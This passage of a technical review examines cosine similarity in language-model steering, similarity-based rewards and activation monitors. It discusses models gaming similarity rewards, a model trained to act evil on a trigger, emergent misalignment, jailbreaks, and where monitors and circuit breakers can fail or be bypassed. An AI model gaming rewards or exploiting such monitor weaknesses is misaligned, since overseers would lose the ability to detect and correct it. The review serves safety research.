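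In a better test, reported in an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector as long as v and measured how far the next-token scores moved. For formality in Llama, steering with v moved the scores by 119, and adding the random vector moved them by another 64. Across all traits and both models, the second movement was between 54% and 105% of the first. The second movement should have been close to zero if most directions had no effect on the output.

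They draw the opposite conclusion because replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the scores even more, by 137 in the formality example. But a replacement removes the effect of v as well as adding a random effect. If the two effects are at right angles, the expected distance by Pythagoras' theorem is √(119² + 64²) = 135, almost exactly what they found. The larger distance therefore doesn't suggest that the added vector was harmless.

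Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that random changes to the scores may still leave a trait unchanged if they don't favour any particular kind of answer. That is plausible, but it would mean only that a coarse measure of behaviour stays the same, not that the outputs are identical. Other results in the paper don't fit even this weaker claim. With 50 random directions, the average d for sentiment was 0.27 in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen. In a test across different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but noisier scores have a larger standard deviation, which would make d smaller.

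### Opposite vectors with similar scores

One comparison used two vectors made from the same prompts, the average difference and the first principal direction of the hidden states. The reported cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32 over the ten combinations of trait and model, but the differences in trait scores were small, with d between −0.11 and 0.25.

The sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, because u and −u account for the same variance. The paper doesn't explain how the sign was chosen, so the cosine of −0.54 could equally have been +0.54. A low cosine also means little here, because the principal direction may have nothing to do with the trait. It is the direction of greatest variance, which could reflect the topic of the prompts or an outlier dimension.

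Two vectors would also get similar scores if neither did much. Venkatesh and Kurapath say their steering vectors shifted behaviour as intended, but they report no effect sizes relative to the unsteered model. Without these, we can't tell whether the vectors are equivalent or both ineffective.

A small d doesn't establish that two vectors have equivalent effects either. For the pair with a cosine of −0.54, d was 0.19. With 100 independent answers per vector, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.47. The whole interval would have to lie between −0.2 and 0.2 to show equivalence by the paper's own standard. Using the same prompts for both vectors could narrow the interval, but the paper doesn't report an interval for this comparison.

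### Over 800 vectors that produce code

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment posted on an online forum in 2024. A researcher started with a steering vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code, then used gradient descent to find a second vector, at right angles to the first, that produced similar hidden states eight layers later. The researcher repeated the search, keeping each new vector at right angles to all the earlier ones. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, more than 800 of these vectors still made the model write code.

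Critics on the forum suggested that all these vectors might share a small component along one true "code" direction. The squares of a direction's cosines with a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors can each have a cosine of up to 1/√800, or about 0.035, with the same direction. The new vectors had a length of about 20, so each could have a projection of about 0.7 onto the code direction. The original vector, with length 7, would need a cosine of 0.1 to match that. The new vectors stopped working when the researcher shortened them to length 7, which supports this explanation.

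This explanation doesn't fit all the results. The average of 20 such vectors has the same projection onto the shared direction as each vector alone, so it should also make the model write code. But the model refused the request. When the researcher scaled the average up to the length of a single vector, the model wrote code again, so the effect isn't simply proportional to the projection onto that direction.

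Either way, two vectors at right angles can have the same visible effect. But the search was designed to find such vectors, so we can't infer from it how often steering vectors made from ordinary prompt pairs behave like this. The new vectors also had to be nearly three times as long as the original. Orthogonal directions also need not act independently, as Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025.

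### How much does cosine lose by ignoring length?

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Scaling every hidden state to length 1 lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points for any model and dataset. Probes given only the length were 45% to 58% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

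This supports using cosine in one respect, since discarding length loses almost no information about these concepts. But specifying a direction in 4,096 dimensions takes 4,095 independent numbers, while a length is only one, so it would be surprising if length carried much information. The states' lengths also varied by only about 4% to 15% within a dataset in the Llama and Qwen models, so scaling them changed little. Gemma-2-9B is a harder test because its lengths varied by 17% to 88%, and it also lost less than one point.

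The probes also take whole hidden states as input, so the result doesn't show what the angle between two steering vectors means. A probe can detect the concept using only a few directions, while cosine similarity depends on all of them.

Length matters more when a vector changes what the model writes. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each hidden state until its cosine with the steering direction reached a target, and either kept the hidden state's length or increased it by 20%. They measured the gain on tasks such as writing positive or non-toxic text, and how much the steering raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

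| Target cosine | Task gain in points, same length | Task gain in points, 20% longer | Perplexity relative to no steering, same length | Perplexity relative to no steering, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 152 | 84 |

At a given cosine, the extra length hardly affected the task gain, but at a target cosine of 0.7 it nearly halved the perplexity, though both versions were still far too disruptive to use. Two interventions can therefore point in exactly the same direction but damage the text by quite different amounts.

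### Persona vectors early in training

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test of what a low cosine means. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, and developers also use these vectors to monitor models. The researchers made vectors for four traits, including evil and sycophancy, at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B.

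The earliest usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was about 0.3, but they could still steer the finished model after all its later training. All vectors had the same length relative to the hidden states, and the researchers compared the results with no steering and with random vectors. The experiments on opposite vectors lacked these controls.

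A cosine of 0.3 is low for two vectors that supposedly represent the same trait, but it is about 19 standard deviations above chance in 4,096 dimensions. At that cosine, 30% of the early vector's length lies along the final direction, which may be enough to explain why it still steers the finished model. Vectors from later in training had higher cosines with the final ones and generally steered the finished model more strongly.

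Moskvoretskii and colleagues also made three vectors for evil in the final pretrained model, using character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Each pair had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The model's average evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 1.6 without steering. The three vectors raised it by between 9.9 and 12.8 points, so by that measure they did nearly the same thing.

In the answers, the vector from descriptions produced more cases of someone lashing out after an insult to their ego, while the one from dialogues produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. The low cosines may therefore reflect real differences that a single score for evil hides. Replacing the model that judged which examples to include gave vectors with cosines of at least 0.93 with the originals, so noise from that judge alone doesn't explain the low cosines.

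Whether two vectors do the same thing thus depends on which of their effects we compare. Suppose that one vector is (1, 3) and another is (1, −3), and that the first coordinate makes a model harmful while the second changes its style. The cosine between them is −0.8, but both make the model equally harmful. The angle could mislead a safety team that only wants to prevent harm, because only the first coordinate matters to that team.

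### Do misaligned models share a direction?

The question matters in practice for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. If different training sets all push a model in the same direction, developers could look for that direction or remove it. Otherwise, a defence against one kind of misalignment might not work against others.

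The best evidence for a shared direction comes from changing the models rather than measuring angles. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction from one misaligned model and found that removing it also reduced misaligned answers in models fine-tuned on different data. Researchers at OpenAI identified a "toxic persona" feature that was active in several misaligned versions of GPT-4o, and confirmed by steering that it affected their behaviour. They also found features that differed between training sets, such as separate ones for obviously wrong and subtly wrong advice, so models can have both shared and distinct components.

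A draft analysis posted on a forum compares six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from three research groups. Its main evidence for separate mechanisms is the angles between steering vectors.

| Training data of the two models | Cosine between their steering vectors |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, two groups | 0.85 |
| Risky financial advice and risky sports advice | 0.75 |
| Profanity and malicious answers | 0.41 |
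| Malicious answers and bad medical advice | −0.08 |
| Profanity and bad medical advice | −0.24 |

Different groups trained the two medical models, so the high cosine between their vectors suggests that the data shaped the vectors more than the random seed or the details of the training code did. The low cosines are harder to interpret because one group trained both the profanity model and the malicious one, while other groups trained all the models that give bad advice. Either the type of data or the training procedure could therefore explain the low cosines.

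Each steering vector is a fine-tuned model's average state on harmful prompts minus its average state on neutral ones. An aligned model would also have such a vector, since it has to recognise harmful prompts to refuse them. The angles may therefore partly reflect how each model represents the prompts rather than what makes it misbehave.

The draft's steering results also conflict with its claim of independence. Vectors from the group with the profanity and malicious models were 57% to 64% effective at inducing misalignment in the main advice group's models, and completely separate mechanisms shouldn't transfer that well. Vectors from the main advice group were only 12% to 15% effective on the other group's models. Cosine similarity can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever vector comes first.

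High cosines between vectors from misaligned models also need a control. If researchers make each vector by subtracting the original model's states from the fine-tuned model's, two vectors can be similar because both models learned to give short answers or adopted the format of the training data. Fine-tuning the same model on good advice in the same format would show how much of the cosine comes from such changes. To show that the remaining shared component matters for misalignment, researchers would still have to remove it from the other misaligned models and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction.

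## What happens when a model is trained to raise or lower a similarity score?

A similarity score needs to be more reliable for training than for measurement, because the optimiser changes the model in whatever way moves the score. An encoder that scores one answer in a hundred too high can still be good enough for measurement, but training on its scores makes that kind of answer common.

Developers use similarity scores in training either as a reward for answers close to a reference answer or as an added loss that moves the model's hidden states towards or away from other vectors.

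### Scoring an answer against a reference

The simplest reward runs the answer and the reference through an encoder and takes the cosine between the two vectors. BERTScore compares the texts token by token instead, usually with hidden states from a model that had no contrastive training. If the reference has token states r_1 to r_m and the answer has a_1 to a_n, then

recall = (1/m) Σ_i max_j cos(r_i, a_j)

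precision = (1/n) Σ_j max_i cos(r_i, a_j)

BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reference has two tokens whose best matches in the answer score 0.9 and 0.7, so recall is 0.8. If the answer has those two matching tokens and a third whose best match scores 0.2, precision is 0.6 and BERTScore is 0.69.

A shared mean makes these scores closer together, but that alone does little harm in GRPO. For each group of answers, GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 have the same effect as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The narrow range becomes a problem when developers add a second reward, because a check worth 0 or 1 would far outweigh a similarity score that varies by only 0.02.

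Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, corrected for this by subtracting the answer's cosine with an average explanation:

reward = 4 × [cos(answer, reference) − cos(answer, average)]

The second cosine differs from answer to answer, so the correction also penalises generic answers. But in principle, a model could now score higher than a copy of the reference by avoiding whatever explanations have in common. If the average explanation is (1, 0) and the reference is (0.8, 0.6), copying the reference earns 4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.8, while an answer at (0, 1) earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Real answers may never be that extreme, since the rewards mostly fell between 0 and 1.

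### How much reward does a wrong answer get?

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences instead of comparing vectors. The task was to give the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, and the reference answer was 6.1 billion. An answer with that figure and a heading for each language scored 0.18. An answer with a wrong figure scored 0.10, more than half the correct answer's score.

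An encoder can also give a high similarity score to statements of different facts. According to *CREDENCE*, statements of a person's birth year and of when their reign began can have a cosine above 0.80 in BGE-large. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that is zero below a threshold τ and (cosine − τ)/(1 − τ) above it. It sets τ to roughly the similarity the model had reached before reinforcement learning, which averaged 0.56. With that threshold, a cosine of 0.80 would earn the wrong fact a reward of 0.55 out of 1. This is only a rough guide, because the paper used a different encoder.

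A model trained with GRPO can still learn from such scores if a correct answer in the group scores higher. But when every answer in the group is wrong, GRPO reinforces the one that most resembles the reference. An exact check would give them all zero, and the model would learn nothing from that group.

Adding a test for contradictions helps only if a high cosine can't outvote it. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) takes a weighted sum of cosine similarity, logical consistency and overlap in named entities, and gives +1 if the sum passes a threshold and −1 otherwise. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, an answer that contradicts the reference but has a cosine of 0.95 and all the right names would score 0.725. It would pass a threshold of 0.7. (The weights and threshold here are illustrative.)

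### When a higher BERTScore meant worse answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of BERTScore with trained judges in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models with GRPO, using four different rewards, on about 29,500 prompts from the datasets ELI5 (questions from Reddit), Alpaca and LongForm. Two rewards were BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. The other two came from trained models. PrefBERT, which has 150 million parameters, predicts a quality rating by comparing an answer with a reference answer, while GRM-Llama-3B rates answers without a reference. GPT-4 then graded answers to about 3,300 test prompts from 1 to 5.

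| Reward | Average grade, 3B model | Graded 4 or 5, 3B model | Average grade, 1.5B model | Graded 4 or 5, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.59 | 53% | 3.21 | 39% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 48% | 2.47 | 7% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 41% | 2.62 | 9% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 71% | 3.74 | 65% |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 72% | 3.79 | 66% |

The 3B model's BERTScore rose by about 0.25 during training while its grades fell slightly. Li and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how often one model's answers would beat another's. From their figures, the 3B model trained on BERTScore would win about 41% of comparisons against the untrained model and 24% against the model trained on PrefBERT.

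Human graders rated BERTScore training more favorably. On 150 prompts, four of the researchers, who couldn't see which model wrote each answer, gave the 3B model an average rating of 3.23 after BERTScore training and 3.21 before it. They reported an average of 3.36 for the model trained with PrefBERT, but its ratings on the three datasets were 3.5, 3.55 and 3.6, so 3.36 can't be the correct average.

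Li and colleagues suggest that BERTScore varied too little to give a strong training signal, but GRPO rescales the rewards, so a small spread alone does not explain the result. The references are at least as likely a cause. The 1.5B model's grades fell most on ELI5, from 3.61 to 2.34, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same references lowered the grade to 2.18. Many of those references are casual Reddit posts, and a model that learns to resemble them will get worse even if the score measures resemblance perfectly.

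### Do better references fix it?

Chang and colleagues got a much better result with BERTScore. They started from Qwen2.5-7B before any instruction training and used 1,000 difficult prompts with five references each, four of them written by strong language models. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.2, compared with 44.1 when it was trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead. Qwen2.5-7B also had more room to improve than Li and colleagues' models, which already followed instructions well.

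The cosine contributed little to the gain, because BLEU training with the same five references also reached 44.2. The choice of references mattered more. BLEU training with references from Gemini alone reached only 34.6, barely above the untrained model. In a related test, Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to score.

Pappone and colleagues found that a cosine reward from an encoder produced better explanations than a reward from a language model acting as judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, with separate rewards for the correct final answer and the right format. Three other language models then compared the explanations. The encoder reward reached an Elo rating of 1554, compared with 1507 for ROUGE-L and 1481 for the judge reward. Its 73-point lead over the judge reward corresponds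 to winning about 60% of comparisons. Accuracy was almost identical, at 0.581 for the encoder reward and 0.580 for the other two. So the cosine reward seems to have improved the explanations, while the separate reward for correct answers trained accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues' results on Tibetan were mixed. They compared Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning with an encoder reward against the same model fine-tuned directly on reference texts. A language model judge preferred the reward-trained model's headlines by 51.2% to 35.1%, but preferred the fine-tuned model's translations by 59.2% to 33.5%. The fine-tuned model's translations also had a higher cosine (0.83 instead of 0.72), even though only the reward-trained model was trained on cosine. Reinforcement learning used a learning rate 40 times smaller than fine-tuning did, which may explain both the lower cosine and why the reward-trained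 model retained more of its Chinese. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about what happens when training optimizes the reward more strongly.

### Which loopholes do models find?

A model can exploit a matching score by repeating itself or padding its text. *MaskSearch* (2025) rewarded a search agent for the share of reference tokens that appeared in its answer, and the agent learned to add irrelevant text. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques wrote far too many points. A score that also counted precision stopped working later in training, when the model began repeating identical critiques.

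BERTScore has much the same weaknesses. Extra text rarely lowers recall, because each reference token keeps its best match. Precision penalises irrelevant padding, but repeating a sentence that already matches should leave both scores almost unchanged. This is an inference from the formula, and Li and colleagues' 3B model didn't learn to pad or repeat. After BERTScore training, its answers fell from 194 words to 180 and were about as repetitive as before. But they tended to be generic. For example, when asked to categorise three AI technologies, the model defined each one. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), which rewards a small model for resembling a larger one's output, warns of the same problem with templated answers.

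Zhang and colleagues found that without a separate check on the script, their model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. They call this reward hacking and attribute it to a loophole specific to multilingual encoders. Their encoder had learned to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so mixing the two languages would probably lower the cosine very little. But their results suggest that this was not reward hacking, because a model that exploited the cosine should have ended up with a high one. In the one run they report without the check, which also rewarded BLEU, the average cosine was 0.23, down from 0.56 before reinforcement learning.

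Models can exploit trained judges too. In Li and colleagues' experiment, answers from the model trained with GRM-Llama-3B reached the 1,024-token maximum by step 60 and ended up averaging 710 words. GPT-4 graded this model highest among the trained ones, but the human graders gave it 2.55, well below the untrained model's score.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) also found a judge more useful than BERTScore, with a similar caveat. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a text from a single hidden state, using DPO on pairs of good and bad reconstructions. When they chose the pairs by BERTScore, nothing improved, including BERTScore itself (0.424 before, 0.423 after). When they used a language model to choose pairs by whether the reconstruction kept the gist, the gist score rose from 0.254 to 0.363, but BERTScore fell to 0.348.

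The same model did the choosing and the final scoring, so some of that gain may come from exploiting flaws in its scoring. The main experiments repeated the training for several rounds, and the share of highly repetitive outputs from one decoder rose from 1.5% to 36.6%, even though the preferred examples never included a highly repetitive text.

### Pushing harmful states away from their old direction

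Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used cosine to change a model's hidden states directly. Their method, representation rerouting, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy with two losses:

- On harmful text, the loss is max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)), which is zero once the new state is at right angles to the old one or beyond.
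- On harmless text, the loss is the distance ‖h_old − h_new‖, which keeps the states where they were.

Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weights. Zou and colleagues applied it at layers 10 and 20. Averaged over direct requests and nine kinds of attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. They also tried pushing harmful states towards one fixed random vector, but that version did not converge.

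### What does the rerouting loss allow?

Training can bring the loss to zero while leaving most of the state unchanged. For example, the old state might be (10, 1, 2), where the first coordinate is an outlier dimension. If training changes only that coordinate, to −0.5, the inner product of the old and new states is −5 + 1 + 4 = 0, so the loss is also zero.

Changing only the outlier, which moves the state by 10.5, is also close to the smallest change that makes the new state orthogonal to the old one. The squared distance between two orthogonal states is ‖h_old‖² + ‖h_new‖², so the new state has to be at least 10.2 away from the old one. Changing only the other two coordinates would move the state by at least 47, because they would have to cancel the outlier's contribution of 100 to the dot product.

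A shared mean allows the same shortcut. In the earlier example, where the mean μ has length 30 and the deviation has length 10, replacing μ with −μ/9 reduces the cosine to zero without changing the deviation.

Training can also lower the cosine by adding a large vector to the old state. If the added vector is perpendicular to the old state and ten times as long, the cosine falls to about 0.1, although the old state is still fully present in the sum. The next normalisation step would shrink the old state to about a tenth of its usual size, which could be enough to disrupt the output. Zou and colleagues observed that the states often became dramatically longer once the circuit breaker took effect. This is consistent with adding a large vector, though other changes could also lengthen the states.

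We can only infer from the formula that training takes the shortcut through a few coordinates, because Zou and colleagues' plots of cosine and length can't show which coordinates changed. The fall in compliance shows that something important changed, and altering the shared mean may itself be disruptive, as it was when Tuomi removed it from Phi-2. A more direct test would be to restore only the dominant coordinates to their old values and check whether the harmful answers return. If they did, the harmful content would still be present in the other coordinates, and an attacker who can edit the model's states might recover it easily.

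### Lowering the average cosine moves the mean

A related loss has been easier to check. CosReg penalises a model when its hidden states have a high average cosine with one another, in the hope of spreading them evenly over all directions. For M states in a batch, each scaled to length 1 and written ĥ, it adds

λ (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} ⟨ĥ_i, ĥ_j⟩

to the ordinary loss. Because the average cosine depends only on the mean of the scaled states, the penalty is indifferent to how they vary around it. For example, the four states (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have a mean of zero and the lowest possible penalty, but the first coordinate has 100 times the variance of the second.

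Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested the penalty, called CosReg, on the last layer of BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT during fine-tuning. CosReg changed the mean mostly in a single coordinate. IsoScore* is 1 when the variance is equal in every direction and 0 when one direction has all of it. After training with CosReg on a sentiment task, the three models scored between 0.004 and 0.007, so their variance was still extremely uneven.

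This result makes the shortcut in representation rerouting more plausible, because an optimiser did lower a cosine largely through one coordinate. It doesn't prove that rerouting takes the shortcut, because CosReg compares different tokens within one model, while rerouting compares old and new states for the same text. Zou and colleagues' models were also much larger.

CosReg didn't help the models do their tasks either. Across three models and nine tasks, the penalty lowered the average score in 20 of 27 cases, mostly by less than a point. Rudman and Eickhoff also trained with a penalty based on IsoScore*, which can make the variance more or less even. Making it less even improved most of the scores, while making it more even tended to lower them.

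## Can a cosine threshold monitor a model?

A monitor only reads a model's hidden states, so it avoids the problem that training on a similarity score changes the model to suit the score. The developer picks a direction v of length 1 for a trait such as dishonesty. The monitor scores each hidden state h against v and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score can be the projection ⟨h, v⟩ or the cosine ⟨h, v⟩/‖h‖.

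Most published monitors score a state by its projection onto the trait direction v. The shared mean μ then adds the same amount, ⟨μ, v⟩, to every score, and the threshold can be set to allow for it. The cosine also depends on the length of the whole state. Suppose v = (0, 1) and the first coordinate is an outlier dimension. The state (10, 2) has a projection of 2 and a cosine of 0.20, while (40, 4) has a projection of 4 and a cosine of 0.10. A cosine threshold of 0.15 would therefore flag only the state with less of the trait. However, a projection threshold may not carry over to another layer or model, because if the states there are twice as long, their projections double while their cosines stay the same.

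### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic developed a widely used monitor of this kind in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Moskvoretskii and colleagues built on the same four-step method.

1. Have the model answer a set of questions under system prompts that call for the trait, and again under prompts that call for its opposite.
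2. Let a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and drop answers that don't do what the prompt asked.
3. Average the hidden states at one layer over the tokens of each remaining answer.
4. Subtract the average for the opposite behaviour from the average for the trait.

Chen and colleagues projected a model's hidden states onto this vector to track how strongly the model expresses a trait and to predict how fine-tuning will shift its character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the projections matched behaviour in a model trained to act evil only when its prompt contains a trigger. With the trigger, projections onto the evil vector rose sharply and the answers became more evil. Successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) also raised the projection.

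These results are weaker as evidence that the projection can give early warning. That study averaged the hidden states over the model's answer, as did *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which scored how models played simple economic games. This average is available only after the model has written the answer, and the projection may partly reflect what the answer says. A judge model could detect the same thing by reading the text.

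### Flagging training data

Persona vectors can also flag training examples before anyone trains on them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give Chen and colleagues' formula for a prompt x with the training answer y:

projection difference = ⟨a(x, y) − a(x, y′), v⟩

Here a(x, y) is the average hidden state over the training answer, and y′ is the answer the model itself would give. Suppose v represents evil. A training answer about medieval torture has a projection of 7, but the model's own answer has 6.5, so training on it should change little. A training answer that gives bad medical advice has a projection of 3, but the model's own answer has 0. The projection difference is 3 for the medical advice and 0.5 for the torture answer, so it ranks the medical advice higher even though the torture answer has the larger raw projection.

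This baseline adds time because the model has to answer every prompt. For 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues needed 142 seconds with the baseline and 57 without it. Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much each example changes the model, took 1,161 seconds. *DataShield* (2026) avoids generating answers by subtracting the projection of the prompt's last token instead. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 samples it rated riskiest made attacks on the model much more successful, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 it rated safest preserved the model's safety.

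Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, by removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining the model. Both projection scores beat influence functions when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as it did with bad medical advice. Both projection scores did much worse on maths solutions with deliberate mistakes, where the raw projection sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

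The raw projection did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations. Training on the full dataset raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% with the lowest projections gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score as the full dataset. Some of that improvement may come from training on less data.

### How often is the alarm wrong?

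In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) report error rates for a monitor they tested on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on data that might cause emergent misalignment. The monitor uses seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, each computed as the difference between two average hidden states. At every checkpoint, they averaged the hidden states for 115 neutral prompts, projected the average onto the seven directions, and subtracted the original model's projections. A regression fitted to other training runs used the results to predict the rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate passed 6%.

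The comparison was a single evil vector, built following Chen and colleagues. The test covered 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Directions | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
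| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |

The seven traits did better than the evil vector only when a more flexible regression combined them. The choice of traits still mattered, because a random forest using seven random directions instead missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

Nearly half the checkpoints in this test were dangerous. If only one in 100 were, about 33% of the best monitor's alarms and 4% of the evil vector's would be correct. The 33% figure is a little harsh on the best monitor, since all five of its false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. It raised none in the 12 runs that stayed safe, though that is a small sample. In the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The monitor is therefore more useful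 for deciding when to run expensive behavioural tests than for predicting trouble.

A cosine threshold would have failed on two of the four models. In Llama and Gemma, nearly every dataset moved the average state in the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.98 to the main direction of drift. Harmless maths problems and bad medical advice differed only in how far they moved it. In Mistral and Qwen, the direction carried some information too. Distance alone isn't enough either. When Nghiem and colleagues trained Llama on the same prompts about extreme sports with either safe or dangerous answers, the safe answers moved the average state 72% as far as the dangerous ones.

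### The assistant axis

A model can also drift out of character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study with authors from Anthropic, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a bard, a lawyer and a ghost, and averaged its hidden states over the answers it gave as each character. The axis is the model's average hidden state in its ordinary assistant persona minus the average over the characters.

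The researchers used cosine to compare vectors. For instance, at the middle layer, the axis has a cosine above 0.71 with the first principal direction of the characters. They tracked conversations using the projection onto the axis, which stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing tasks but fell in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the model's own nature.

They also tested whether a low projection predicts harm. The model answered one question in character and then received a harmful request. The projection in the first answer had an absolute correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second answers, so it explains 15% to 27% of the variance. The model rarely gave a harmful second answer when its first was near the assistant end of the axis. At the other end, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful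 answers. An alarm triggered by low projections would therefore flag a lot of harmless role-play.

Lu and colleagues use the threshold to correct the model instead of raising an alarm. If the projection falls below a value τ, they add just enough of v to bring it back:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

With a threshold τ of 5, a state with a projection of 2 moves up by 3, and one with a projection of 7 doesn't change. Lu and colleagues tried four percentiles of the observed projections as thresholds and chose the 25th, which is close to the average projection for ordinary assistant answers. That threshold would be useless as an alarm because about half of all normal answers could fall below it, but it does little damage as a correction because a state just below it barely moves. The correction reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering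 scores on four ability tests. Lu and colleagues chose the settings on the same tests, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

### A switch that acts on a cosine

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, do use a cosine threshold. Adding a refusal vector to the hidden states of Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, raised its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 19.3% to 98.0%, but also raised it on harmless prompts from 1.0% to 91.8%. Their method, CAST, adds the vector only when the prompt meets a condition. It compares the hidden state h with its own projection onto a condition vector c:

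cos(h, proj_c h) = |⟨h, c⟩| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

The projection points along c or directly away from it, so the score is the absolute value of the ordinary cosine. A state and its opposite get the same score. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also squash the coordinates of the projection, which doesn't change this.)

The condition vector c is the first principal direction of the states for harmful and harmless prompts after subtracting their mean, but the test uses states that still contain the mean. The threshold needs the mean to work. Suppose all states have length 100, and relative to the mean, harmful prompts have a component of −2 along c and harmless ones +2. If the mean has a component of 3 along c, the scores are 0.01 and 0.05, and a threshold of 0.03 separates them. If the mean has no component along c, both kinds of prompt score 0.02 because the score ignores sign, and no threshold can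 separate them.

The example also shows that harmful prompts can have a lower cosine than harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST triggers a refusal when the cosine at layer 7 is below 0.048, which is about the highest value one would expect from random vectors with the same number of dimensions.

Lee and colleagues test many combinations of threshold, layer and comparison direction (above or below the threshold) on labelled prompts and keep the one with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged). Half of the labelled prompts were harmful, but most prompts in ordinary use are harmless, so a threshold chosen this way will probably raise too many false alarms.

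With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts and 2.4% of harmless ones. If the switch's errors are unrelated to the model's own tendency to refuse, the switch activated on about 81% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones. Across seven models, refusal rates were 70% to 91% for harmful prompts and 2% to 7% for harmless ones. But the test was easier because the harmful training prompts were machine-written variations of prompts from the same benchmark as the test prompts.

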